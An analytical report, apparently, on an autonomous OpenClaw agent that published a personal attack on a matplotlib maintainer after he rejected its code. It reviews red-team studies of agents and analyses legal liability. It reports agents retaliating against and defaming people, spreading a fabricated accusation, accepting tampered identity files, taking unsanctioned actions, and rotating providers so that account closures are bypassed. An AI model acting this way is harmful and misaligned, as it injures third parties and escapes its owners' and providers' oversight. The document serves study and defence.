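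More than one of these can be true. Comparing a typical hosted model with a typical self-hosted one would not show which are true, because the models also differ in training. Owners can also retrain downloaded weights so that the model refuses less. That would make self-hosted agents more harmful even if no provider had ever stopped a hosted one.

### The unknown model in the matplotlib case

In his first post, Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward because he wanted to know which model it ran on and what was in its SOUL.md file. According to Shambaugh, the owner later published the file but didn't name any of the models they had switched between. No other first-hand account seems to identify the model, so we can't tell from this case whether a different model would have behaved better.

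Readers of the blog made guesses about the model. One who signs as nstp told Shambaugh that the agent was probably "Qwen K2 Instruct", because open models are good at emotional responses. That name seems to mix up two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Évelyne, the reader who suspected that the owner was playing a character, had seen Claude Opus lose track of much simpler stories and doubted that it could have kept this one going without a person's guidance. Both were judging by style, which is weak evidence because the personality file told the agent how to write.

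Even if the owner named a model, that might not establish which one produced the attack. The attack took many calls to a model, and with an owner who switched models, one could have done the research and another the writing. Probably only the missing session transcript would show which model answered each call.

The public record contains more about the scaffold than about the model. The standing instruction to blog, the lack of any instruction about public actions, and the owner's impatience with questions are all consistent with the scaffold having caused the agent's behavior. But a single case isn't enough to establish that a different model with the same instructions would have done the same.

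The owner's remark that no one company saw everything suggests that companies hosted at least some of the models. If they hosted the one that wrote the post, their oversight did not prevent it. But each company would have seen only some of the requests, and the agent published the post within two hours of submitting its code. A company that reviews accounts after complaints would have acted too late, and one that screens each request would have had to recognise a blog post about a rejected code change as harassment.

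### Would a chatbot have refused?

In his second post, Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude will refuse to write something like the attack if a person asks on their websites, and that this agent "had no such compunctions". If he is right, and the agent was running on some other model, using one of those two instead might have prevented the attack.

He doesn't report what he asked the chatbots, which versions he used or how many times he tried. The comparison also changes several things at once. A person on a website has to ask for the attack directly, so the model receives only a request to insult a named volunteer. The agent's model received a personality file, an order to blog about its work, a record of the code it had written and the comment that rejected it. In that context, the post was another blog entry about its work. The same model could therefore refuse the request on the website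 and still write the post as an agent.

A chatbot would probably also help if asked for an emotional response to discrimination, the milder request that ag, the sceptical reader, had in mind. Anyone can check part of this by giving several hosted models the published SOUL.md and the text of the closed pull request, without the instructions that the chatbot websites add. Shambaugh's claim may well hold for a direct request, but those models might behave differently inside OpenClaw.

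Agents running on Claude have done similar things, though milder than publishing a long essay about a stranger's supposed insecurity. TomWikiAssist publicly accused a Wikipedia editor of harassment after the editor tried to stop it, and Claude models in the AI Village told charities things that were untrue. These cases show that a hosted model with extensive safety training can still make accusations or false claims that affect real people.

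Shambaugh also worried that nobody can shut such agents down. In his first post, he described them as a blend of commercial and open-source models, running on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He is right about the software and about self-hosted models, but a company that hosts a model can still cut off an agent that uses it.

In early 2026 the most capable open-weight models were too large for an ordinary home computer. Many owners who wanted one would have used a hosted copy, which still involves a provider.

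### Experiments with OpenClaw agents

Researchers have tested OpenClaw with several models, and their results support both the training and the scaffold explanations. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) came closest to everyday conditions in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with email accounts and access to a chat server, while twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

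Agents on both models failed. The two Claude agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owner, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. They also let one person's emails fill up their mail server without telling the owner. A Kimi agent called Ash named six researchers in a public post without asking them. Later, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a fabricated accusation against a named man and told it to spread it. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and recipients began writing in about it within minutes.

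This is the experiment most like the attack on Shambaugh, but it fits the version in which the owner ordered the post, because Ash treated the request as coming from its owner. It also doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is more willing than Claude to defame people, because the researchers report trying it only on Ash. Bau Lab, which ran the study, lists Ash in eight of the sixteen cases on its website, more than any other agent. The Kimi and Claude agents also had different owners and chat servers. Shapira and colleagues were trying to establish that such failures happen, not to estimate how often.

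One of their cases shows why a single incident is not enough to judge a model. A researcher asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, which had the same model and owner, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. In a shared channel, Doug then described the request as manipulation, and Mira said it would stop accepting such requests from that person. Earlier conversations can therefore change how an agent responds even when the model stays the same.

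Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents acted on their own. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to work independently. Bugs in OpenClaw's scheduled tasks explain some of this, but the agents kept asking after an update partly fixed the bugs. The matplotlib agent's owner had told it to create its own scheduled tasks and answer comments without asking. If Shapira and colleagues' agents are typical, those instructions strongly affected how independently the matplotlib agent acted.

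### Four hosted models in the same setup

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, made a cleaner comparison. They ran four hosted models in turn on one OpenClaw installation, connected to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini. They tested each model on 88 cases and repeated the whole set five times. They left the agent unaltered in 12 cases, and in the other 76 they altered its long-term memory, its identity files (which include SOUL.md) or its skills (add-ons that give it new abilities).

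The harms included leaking private data, losing money and deleting files. The researchers counted a harmful action only if the agent carried it out without checking first, and they confirmed it from outside evidence, such as an email arriving at its destination. They counted stopping to ask a question as safe.

| Model | No tampering | Altered memory | Altered identity files | Altered skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
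| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |

The first column is the most relevant to ordinary owners because nobody had interfered with the agent's files. Each model ran 12 cases five times, for a total of 60 trials. Claude Opus 4.6 did something harmful in 6 of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the trials covered only 12 different situations.

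Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and not specific to any model, because tampering raised the rate of harm for all four. This is true, but the models still differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 with altered identity files did harm slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro with clean ones. With altered identity files, one of the two Claude models did harm in 85% of trials and the other in 33%. Anthropic makes and hosts both, so the gap probably comes from a difference in training or ability, not from the provider.

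The scaffold had an equally large effect. When the researchers added safety principles to the operating rules of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one about confirming before acting on outside systems, its rate without tampering fell from 26.7% to 13.3%. A security add-on that gave the model a checklist to follow before acting reduced the rate to 1.7%, or one trial in 60. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the checklist was therefore safer than Claude Opus 4.6 without it. The checklist had little effect when it was only left in the agent's folder, because the agent didn't open it unprompted. The researchers had to load it at the start of each session.

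The line about confirming first resembles the one missing from the matplotlib agent's SOUL.md. In this experiment, such instructions halved the number of harmful actions. When the researchers also tampered with the agent's files, the rate of harmful actions averaged about 60% even with the added principles. An owner who restored the line would probably reduce the risk but shouldn't rely on it.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also tested how often agents accept harmful changes to their own identity files. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of them and GPT-5.4 accepted 96%. When the researchers instructed the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files, the average share of harmful changes that the four models accepted fell from 87% to 5%. But the agents also rejected nearly all legitimate changes. An owner who wants an agent to learn overnight would be tempted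 to remove that instruction.

### OpenClaw and five variants

Several companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw and five of these versions the same 205 harmful requests, ranging from gathering information about a machine to destroying data. They ran OpenClaw itself with two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

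OpenClaw carried out 40 of the requests (20%) with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 (24%) with Kimi K2.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models differed more in particular categories. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 requests to obtain passwords and similar secrets, while Kimi K2.5 carried out four. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse on requests to explore the machine and its network.

KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's own service built on OpenClaw, also uses Kimi K2.5, but it carried out 84 of the requests, or 41%. Changing the scaffold added 34 harmful actions, while changing the model had added ten. Wang, Gao and colleagues think KimiClaw's tools and looser controls let it carry tasks further. That is plausible, though Moonshot AI might also serve the model differently in its own product. KimiClaw did better on requests to send data out of the system, carrying out none of the 15, while OpenClaw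 with the same model carried out three.

Many of the successful requests were for ordinary facts about a computer, which an administrator might also ask for. Without the two categories that consist mostly of such requests, 162 requests remain. OpenClaw carried out 14 of these with GPT-5.4 mini and 24 with Kimi K2.5, and KimiClaw carried out 50, so the order of the three setups is the same. A little over 1,200 test rounds allows for only about one attempt per request, so repeating the experiment could give somewhat different counts.

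The results for the other variants are much harder to interpret because the scaffold and the model change together. Tencent's QClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4, carried out 55% of the requests, and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw, running on GLM-4.6V, carried out 50%. QClaw's rate doesn't show that Claude was the most dangerous choice, because QClaw also has its own tools and permissions. Only KimiClaw shares a model with one of the OpenClaw tests, so only that comparison isolates the scaffold.

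### What these tests leave out

Nearly all of these tests involve deliberate attacks, in which someone asks the agent for something harmful, impersonates its owner or tampers with its files. As far as anyone knows, nobody was attacking the matplotlib agent when it retaliated against Shambaugh. A model that is good at spotting malicious strangers may still respond badly to ordinary rejection.

Ash handled pressure unevenly. It refused more than a dozen disguised attempts to make it pass on harmful instructions. But when a researcher it had named in public said they were upset, Ash apologised, deleted parts of its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. Its owner ended the episode with one message telling it to stay. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness caused the excessive concessions. The matplotlib agent responded to rejection in the opposite way, but the two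 agents had different personality files and perhaps different models, so the contrast can't show which caused the difference.

The main exception is the 12 cases without tampering in the experiment by Wang, Tu and colleagues, but they measure whether an agent checks before acting, not whether it retaliates. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested hosted models with their safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and replies) switched off. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, one of which put pressure on a real maintainer.

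None of the three studies of OpenClaw compares the same model weights running both on a provider's servers and on the researchers' own, so they offer almost no evidence on whether self-hosting makes an agent more dangerous.

### When a provider cuts off an agent

Providers can interrupt an agent even when the weights of its model are public. Quinn, another of the Bau Lab's Kimi agents, used Moonshot AI's hosted service. When researchers asked it about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and about research on censorship in language models, its replies broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to the provider's servers. The message contained no explanation, so this is an inference from the topics, but the interruptions recurred on sensitive subjects.

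If the inference is right, a provider can stop an agent mid-sentence. The provider could block a post about a private individual in the same way, though harassment is harder to recognise than a banned topic. An owner who ran Kimi K2.5 on their own server would avoid any filter on Moonshot AI's side, but not the refusals the company had trained into the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the use of Claude subscriptions to power always-on agents in other companies' software. Owners could still run these agents on Claude if they paid by usage. *your ai agent is locked to one model openclaw just killed that*, a summary of a video about the change, explains that agents run longer, retry more, call tools and carry more context. This reason concerns cost, and the limits applied equally to an agent that pestered strangers and one that sorted its owner's email.

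By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on May 1 that people could use OpenClaw with paid ChatGPT plans. Some owners moved their agents to other models, and the agents kept running. An agent's files remain when its model changes, so the new model would still have access to any false information about a stranger that the old one had saved.

Nobody seems to have counted how many owners switched and how many gave up. If many gave up, the limits reduced the number of agents, which somewhat supports the provider explanation. But one company alone can't stop an owner who is willing to spend an evening changing the settings.

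Some owners have automated switching between models. *Never Put All Your Eggs in One Basket*, a guide to OpenClaw, describes a setup that chooses among several access keys, models on the owner's machines and cloud providers. It is meant to keep the agent working when keys reach their limits or companies retire models. As a side effect, if one provider closes the owner's account, the next request can go to another provider, and the owner may not notice.

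A refusal by the model itself would probably be harder to get around by accident than a closed account. Systems like this usually switch to another model when a provider returns an error, and a refusal does not count as an error. A closed account might therefore delay a hostile post by only a few seconds, while a refusal could prevent it, at least until the next wake-up. When an owner rotates between models, the safest one offers little protection if the others will write the post.

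The April change also created a natural experiment. Agents that moved from Claude to another model kept most of their files, so researchers could compare how they treated strangers before and after. The comparison would be imperfect, because owners who change models often change other settings too, and OpenClaw was changing quickly. Researchers would also need private transcripts from owners, who have little reason to share embarrassing ones.

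### The missing experiment

A direct test would change the model but keep the scaffold and scenario the same. Researchers could copy matplotlib's code to a private server and create an issue reserved for newcomers. A scripted maintainer, with an invented name and contribution history, would close the agent's pull request with the same comment every time. The agent would have a blog on the same private network. It should not be able to reach any real person, given what happened in the UK test.

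Every run would start with the same version of OpenClaw, the same permissions, the matplotlib agent's published SOUL.md and the same instruction to blog about its work. Each run would need a fresh copy of the files, because agents edit them. After the rejection, each agent would go through the same number of wake-ups. At one wake-up every half hour, 118 would cover the original agent's 59 hours of activity, though the researchers could trigger them faster.

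The researchers should test several hosted models and run at least one open-weight model both through a provider and on their own server. If the same weights wrote more attacks on their server, the provider's filters would be the likely reason. The researchers would have to run the full weights, because the compressed versions people often use on smaller machines can behave differently.

Before the first run, the researchers should define what counts as an attack. People who don't know which model was running would then read everything the agent published and sort it into four groups:

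- nothing about the rejection
- a neutral account of it
- criticism of the decision
- an attack on the maintainer as a person

The researchers would need many runs per model. Suppose a model wrote no attacks in 20 runs. If its true rate were 14%, the chance of that result would be 0.86^20, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 14%. Twenty runs without an attack therefore could not rule out an agent that attacked one in seven of the people who rejected its work, which would be dangerous. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the researchers would need 299 runs without an attack.

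Comparing models also takes many runs. If one model wrote three attacks in 20 runs and another wrote none in 20, the difference could be chance. Even if the two were equally prone to attack, all three attacks would come from the same model about 23% of the time. Reliably telling a true rate of 5% from one of 15% would take around 140 runs with each model.

The real rate may be much lower than any of these. The agent behind the Kai Gritun account sent 103 pull requests, and nobody has reported that it attacked a maintainer who turned one down. If one rejection in a thousand led to an attack, 300 runs would produce no attacks about three times out of four. The researchers might then have to count milder hostility, such as criticism of the maintainer's motives, which is only a rough guide to the worst cases.

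An invented maintainer would have no history elsewhere on the internet, so a model might also recognise the scene as a test and behave better than it would in public. The results would apply only to the versions tested, because providers replace their hosted models every few months.

Once the scene existed, the researchers could also vary the scaffold. Replacing the matplotlib agent's SOUL.md with OpenClaw's default would show how much the personality file contributed, and removing the order to blog would show whether the agent would publish anything without it. In other runs, the owner could send a message asking for an emotional response to discrimination, as ag suggested. If most models wrote the attack after that message but almost never did without it, Shambaugh's 20% estimate of the chance that the owner directed the attack would look too low.

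## Who is liable in law

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because a program is not a legal person. Someone harmed by a personal agent would have to sue its owner, the framework's developers, the company that provides the model, or the platform that hosted the result. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a lawsuit, settlement or regulator's decision over harm a personal agent did to a stranger, so lawyers have to reason from cases about chatbots, website crawlers and agents that companies ran themselves.

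The closest lawsuits concern agents that companies ran. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In November, four other non-profits sued five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several alleged incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI both made and ran the agents that hacked Hugging Face, so LASST does not have to choose between suing an owner and suing a model provider, whereas the victim of a personal agent would.

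The victim could also sue several of the possible defendants together. *Acting with AI* (2026) criticises the habit of putting all the blame on either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system, and notes that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) has long had ways to divide liability. Most of the relevant cases are American, and each state has its own rules on negligence and defamation.

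### Blaming the agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a guide by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, concludes that whoever designs, deploys or controls an AI system may be held responsible for it. But the tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer whom the airline had invited to rely on the chatbot. A stranger harmed by a personal agent would still have to show that its owner owed them a duty.

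California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The governor approved it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to an owner, who uses the AI, as well as to the companies that build it.

Lawyers differ on how far the statute goes. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls it narrow. It creates no new right to sue, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. LASST uses it more ambitiously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST argues OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm "and it is thus responsible", while OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The narrow reading fits the text better. An owner in California can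 no longer avoid liability by blaming the agent, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

### The owner

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the owner owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The matplotlib agent's owner gave it a standing order to blog about its dealings with other people and told it to respond without asking first. Those instructions are good evidence of carelessness, though the owner would reply that the agent had never attacked anyone before. Courts have no settled standard for running an agent, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects in *Agentic AI Part II* that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once good practice is established.

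Most victims' claims would fail because of the type of harm they suffered. American courts usually don't award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with nobody hurt and no property damaged. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income after a gas leak drove local residents away. Maintainers who lost an evening to an agent's pull request have an even weaker case. Kai Gritun's sales emails come under CAN-SPAM, the federal law on commercial email, but ordinary recipients can't sue under it.

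Defamation fits the attack on Shambaugh better because it compensates for damage to reputation. He would have to prove that the post contained a false statement of fact about him, that the owner published it, that the owner was at fault, and that it harmed him.

The post's insults, such as accusing a maintainer of prejudice and of guarding a "little fiefdom", are mostly opinion and would probably not count as statements of fact. Under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Constitution protects opinions unless they imply something that can be proved false. The details that Shambaugh says the agent invented and presented as fact are a better basis for a claim. The case is less clear for the thoughts it made up for him. A fabricated quotation can be defamatory, as the Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), but most readers would recognise these thoughts as speculation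 about his motives.

The owner set up the blog and ordered the posts, so a court could well treat the owner as the publisher. It is less clear whether the owner would be liable without being personally at fault. If the agent were an employee, the employer would usually be liable for what the agent published on the job, even if the employer had done nothing wrong. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under that approach, the owner can't shift the blame to the program, but the victim has to prove that the owner was personally careless.

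#### An owner who never read the post

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault. Most states require a private person who sues to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care over whether the statements were true. The owner says they never read the post. If so, it would be hard to show they knew it was false, but they could still have been negligent.

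The best precedent for the owner is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), from a state trial court in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely connected Mark Walters, a radio host, with financial misconduct. The chatbot had warned several times that it could not read the document, according to Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?*, and the journalist did not believe the claim. The judge ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

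- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- He had no damages to recover.

The judge rejected the idea that operating a model is negligent simply because the model makes mistakes. An agent's owner could make the same argument.

The argument is weaker for the matplotlib owner. OpenAI had evidence that it had tried to reduce errors, and it had warned its users. The owner, by their own account, let a program publish essays about named people without reading them. Visitors to the blog saw an ordinary post, with none of the warnings the journalist received. A newspaper that printed unread articles about private individuals would struggle to show reasonable care, and an owner who did the same with a blog probably would too. No court has ruled on this question.

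The owner of the agent in the matplotlib case worsened their legal position by leaving the post up after learning of the hostile reactions to it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court let a woman sue a bar's owners because the bartender had not removed a defamatory message about her from the toilet wall after learning of it. Courts have been reluctant to extend this rule to websites that host other people's writing, but this post was on a blog that belonged to the owner's own project.

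The defence could also argue that Shambaugh was a public figure in the debate about AI contributions. He would then have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. That would be hard to prove against an owner who never read the post. But Shambaugh was a volunteer unknown to the general public, and under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) defendants can't make someone a public figure through their own attack. If the owner ordered the post, as Shambaugh thinks possible, the owner's messages might contain evidence of malice.

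An owner could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects users of online services, as well as companies, from liability as the publisher of content that someone else provided. The owner could claim that the model's developer provided the text. This defence seems weak, because the statute counts anyone who is responsible for content "in whole or in part" as providing it, and the owner wrote or approved the instructions.

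Even a plaintiff with a good claim may recover little money. Shambaugh's response worked, most commenters sided with him, and the harm he could show was mainly lost time and distress. Many states also have laws against suits that punish speech, and a plaintiff who loses early under them may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

### The framework's developers

A victim could sue OpenClaw's developers for negligence or under product liability, which makes sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. For product liability, the victim would have to prove that the software counts as a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. The main evidence would be that OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, even though its "ask" mode shows that a safer design was possible.

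The developers' best defence is that the owner changed the product. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md includes a line about checking before public actions, and the matplotlib agent's file did not. Approval prompts for commands might not have stopped the post, since the owner would probably have approved it unread. Steinberger has described the project as unfinished, so the developers might also argue that they warned users.

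Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but a disclaimer does not bind a third party who never accepted the licence. Strict liability would be harder to establish, because it traditionally falls on businesses that sell products, and OpenClaw is free.

Constitutional protection for speech is another obstacle. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their claims against the guide's publisher. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, discusses the case in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* FIRE wants similar protection for AI that gives information, but accepts that an agent acting in the world may raise different questions. That distinction helps victims of agents, because software that posts an essay without asking its owner does more than give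 the owner information.

### The model provider

A provider is less directly involved in the harm than the owner, because it only supplies the text that the framework publishes through the owner's accounts. A defamation plaintiff would have to show that the provider was responsible for that publication and at fault for the falsehood. The provider would cite *Walters*, its terms of use, and the owner's instructions. In the matplotlib case, nobody has named the model.

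Courts have not ruled out such claims. On July 24, 2026, Google failed to get a suit dismissed in which Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that its AI made false statements about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The decision only allows the case to continue. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines how Starbuck might prove actual malice, which a private victim would not normally have to do.

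A victim would have a stronger negligence claim if the provider had received a specific warning. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked and harassed her. She says OpenAI's safety system deactivated his account, an employee restored it, and the company did nothing after promising to act on her complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces these allegations, which no court had tested. Such a warning would have come too late to prevent the attack on Shambaugh.

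A company that only publishes a model's weights could argue that it never saw the request. Suppliers of components that aren't defective generally aren't liable for what other people build with them. The victim would therefore have to prove that the model itself was defective, perhaps by showing that comparable models refuse to write such posts. No published experiment has tested whether they do.

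### The platform

GitHub, which hosted the comment that linked to the attack, has the strongest defence. Under Section 230, the victim can't treat an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection still applies after someone complains about the content, so GitHub would not become liable by leaving the comment up after Shambaugh reported it.

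The owner should count as the comment's content provider even though no person wrote it. The statute defines a content provider as a person or entity, and the owner is a person who was at least partly responsible for the text. GitHub would be in a weaker position if its own agent, Copilot, wrote something defamatory, because the company could then have helped create the content.

### An overloaded website

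If an agent overloads a website, the website's operator could sue for trespass to chattels, an older claim that covers interference with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a price-comparison service to stop crawling eBay's auction site without permission. The crawler sent about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of the total. The judge thought that if he allowed it, other crawlers would follow and together overwhelm the servers.

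California's Supreme Court narrowed the claim of trespass to chattels in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, had sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff on six occasions. The court ruled for him because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. It did not count the time staff spent reading the emails as an injury to the computers.

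Under *Hamidi*, a site would have a claim if an agent crashed it or slowed it badly, but not if the agent merely made it serve unwanted pages. An agent that loaded a page every five seconds would send only about a sixth as many requests as Bidder's Edge did. The worry that others would imitate Bidder's Edge applies better to many personal agents together, but no owner would have done noticeable damage alone.

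The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what a plaintiff must prove, namely that the defendant:

- intentionally accessed a protected computer
- did so without authorisation, or beyond it
- obtained information as a result
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

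In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that collecting public web pages was probably not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though it noted that trespass claims might remain.

#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant shops on Amazon using the customer's account. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit in that case let a platform shut out another company's software even though users had shared their passwords with it. The district court banned the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4.

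The appeals court reasoned that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity sends back instructions, which the customer's computer carries out. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the customer was accessing the site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result and notes that the judges expressly left tort claims open.

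OpenClaw works in much the same way, since software that the owner controls contacts the website. On this reasoning, the owner accesses the site and the model provider does not. The result could differ for hosted versions. JOLT Digest, from the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that the ruling depends on where the agent runs, and that agents are moving onto providers' own servers.

Lawyers disagree about who should bear the risk. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, thinks the court was right because users operate the tool. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, 2026). The court rejected the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

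Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On December 1, a judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This may be because the assistant communicates with Amazon differently on those devices.

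The ruling leaves owners exposed. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers, and the court itself noted that Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service. For an unattended agent, there are two readings:

- If the agent is simply a tool, the owner accesses every site it visits, including one that the owner has never heard of.
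- internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a lawyer's analysis, argues that liability requires a link between a human's deliberate conduct and the machine's act. An owner who asked for help buying a bicycle a month ago may not have chosen tonight's visits in any meaningful sense.

The second reading seems fairer for statutes that require intentional access, particularly since the CFAA is also a criminal law. It would protect an owner less once the site's operator had written to tell them to stop, because letting the agent continue would then be a choice, and *Power Ventures* would support the operator.

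An operator who can't prove intent has to rely on negligence, and a claim for sales lost during an outage may fail because the loss is purely financial. A claim against OpenClaw's developers would face the same problem. The operator could argue that the developers foresaw the danger, since they already spread hourly jobs over several minutes, but the developers could cite the same feature as evidence that they took care.

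| Defendant | Harm | What the victim must prove | Main defence | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | attack post | false statement of fact, publication, carelessness, damage | mostly opinion; never read it; little loss | fair, though damages may be small |
| Owner | overloaded website | deliberate use of the site and real impairment of the server | did not choose the visits; slight effect | fair after a warning, otherwise weak |
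| Framework's developers | attack post | a defective design or warning that caused the post | owner changed the instructions; free software | weak |
| Framework's developers | overloaded website | defective schedule or page loader, and damage beyond lost income | owner's settings; existing limits | weak |
| Model provider | attack post | responsibility for publication, and fault | owner published it; no warning received | weak without a prior complaint |
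| Model provider | overloaded website | that the provider itself accessed the site | owner's computer made the requests | weak, stronger if the provider hosts the agent |
| Platform hosting the text | attack post | that the platform helped to create the text | Section 230 | very weak |
| Company renting out the server | overloaded website | a duty to control its customer | no general duty to police customers | weak |

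### European law

The European Union's revised product liability rules do little for most of these victims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, regardless of how a company supplies it, and counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the rules into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

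The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw is free and a non-profit foundation was due to take charge of it, so the exclusion probably covers its developers. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a guide from a privacy professionals' association, warns that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. OpenClaw sends personal data to whichever model the owner chose, but that does not amount to the project taking the data as payment. A company that sells its own version, as Moonshot AI does with KimiClaw, is not exempt and would also be liable for defects in the free code inside it.

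Even then, the victim must have suffered a type of harm that the law covers. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, covered injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for professional purposes, and loss of personal data files. The final directive keeps broadly the same list, and only individuals can claim. It does not cover damage to Shambaugh's reputation or a company's downtime. An individual whose private files an agent had destroyed would have a better case.

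The EU AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, places few duties on private owners. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. This exemption would probably cover the matplotlib owner's "social experiment", but probably not whoever ran Kai Gritun, because that agent was selling services. The exemption removes only the Act's own duties, so a victim could still sue under national law on defamation or negligence.

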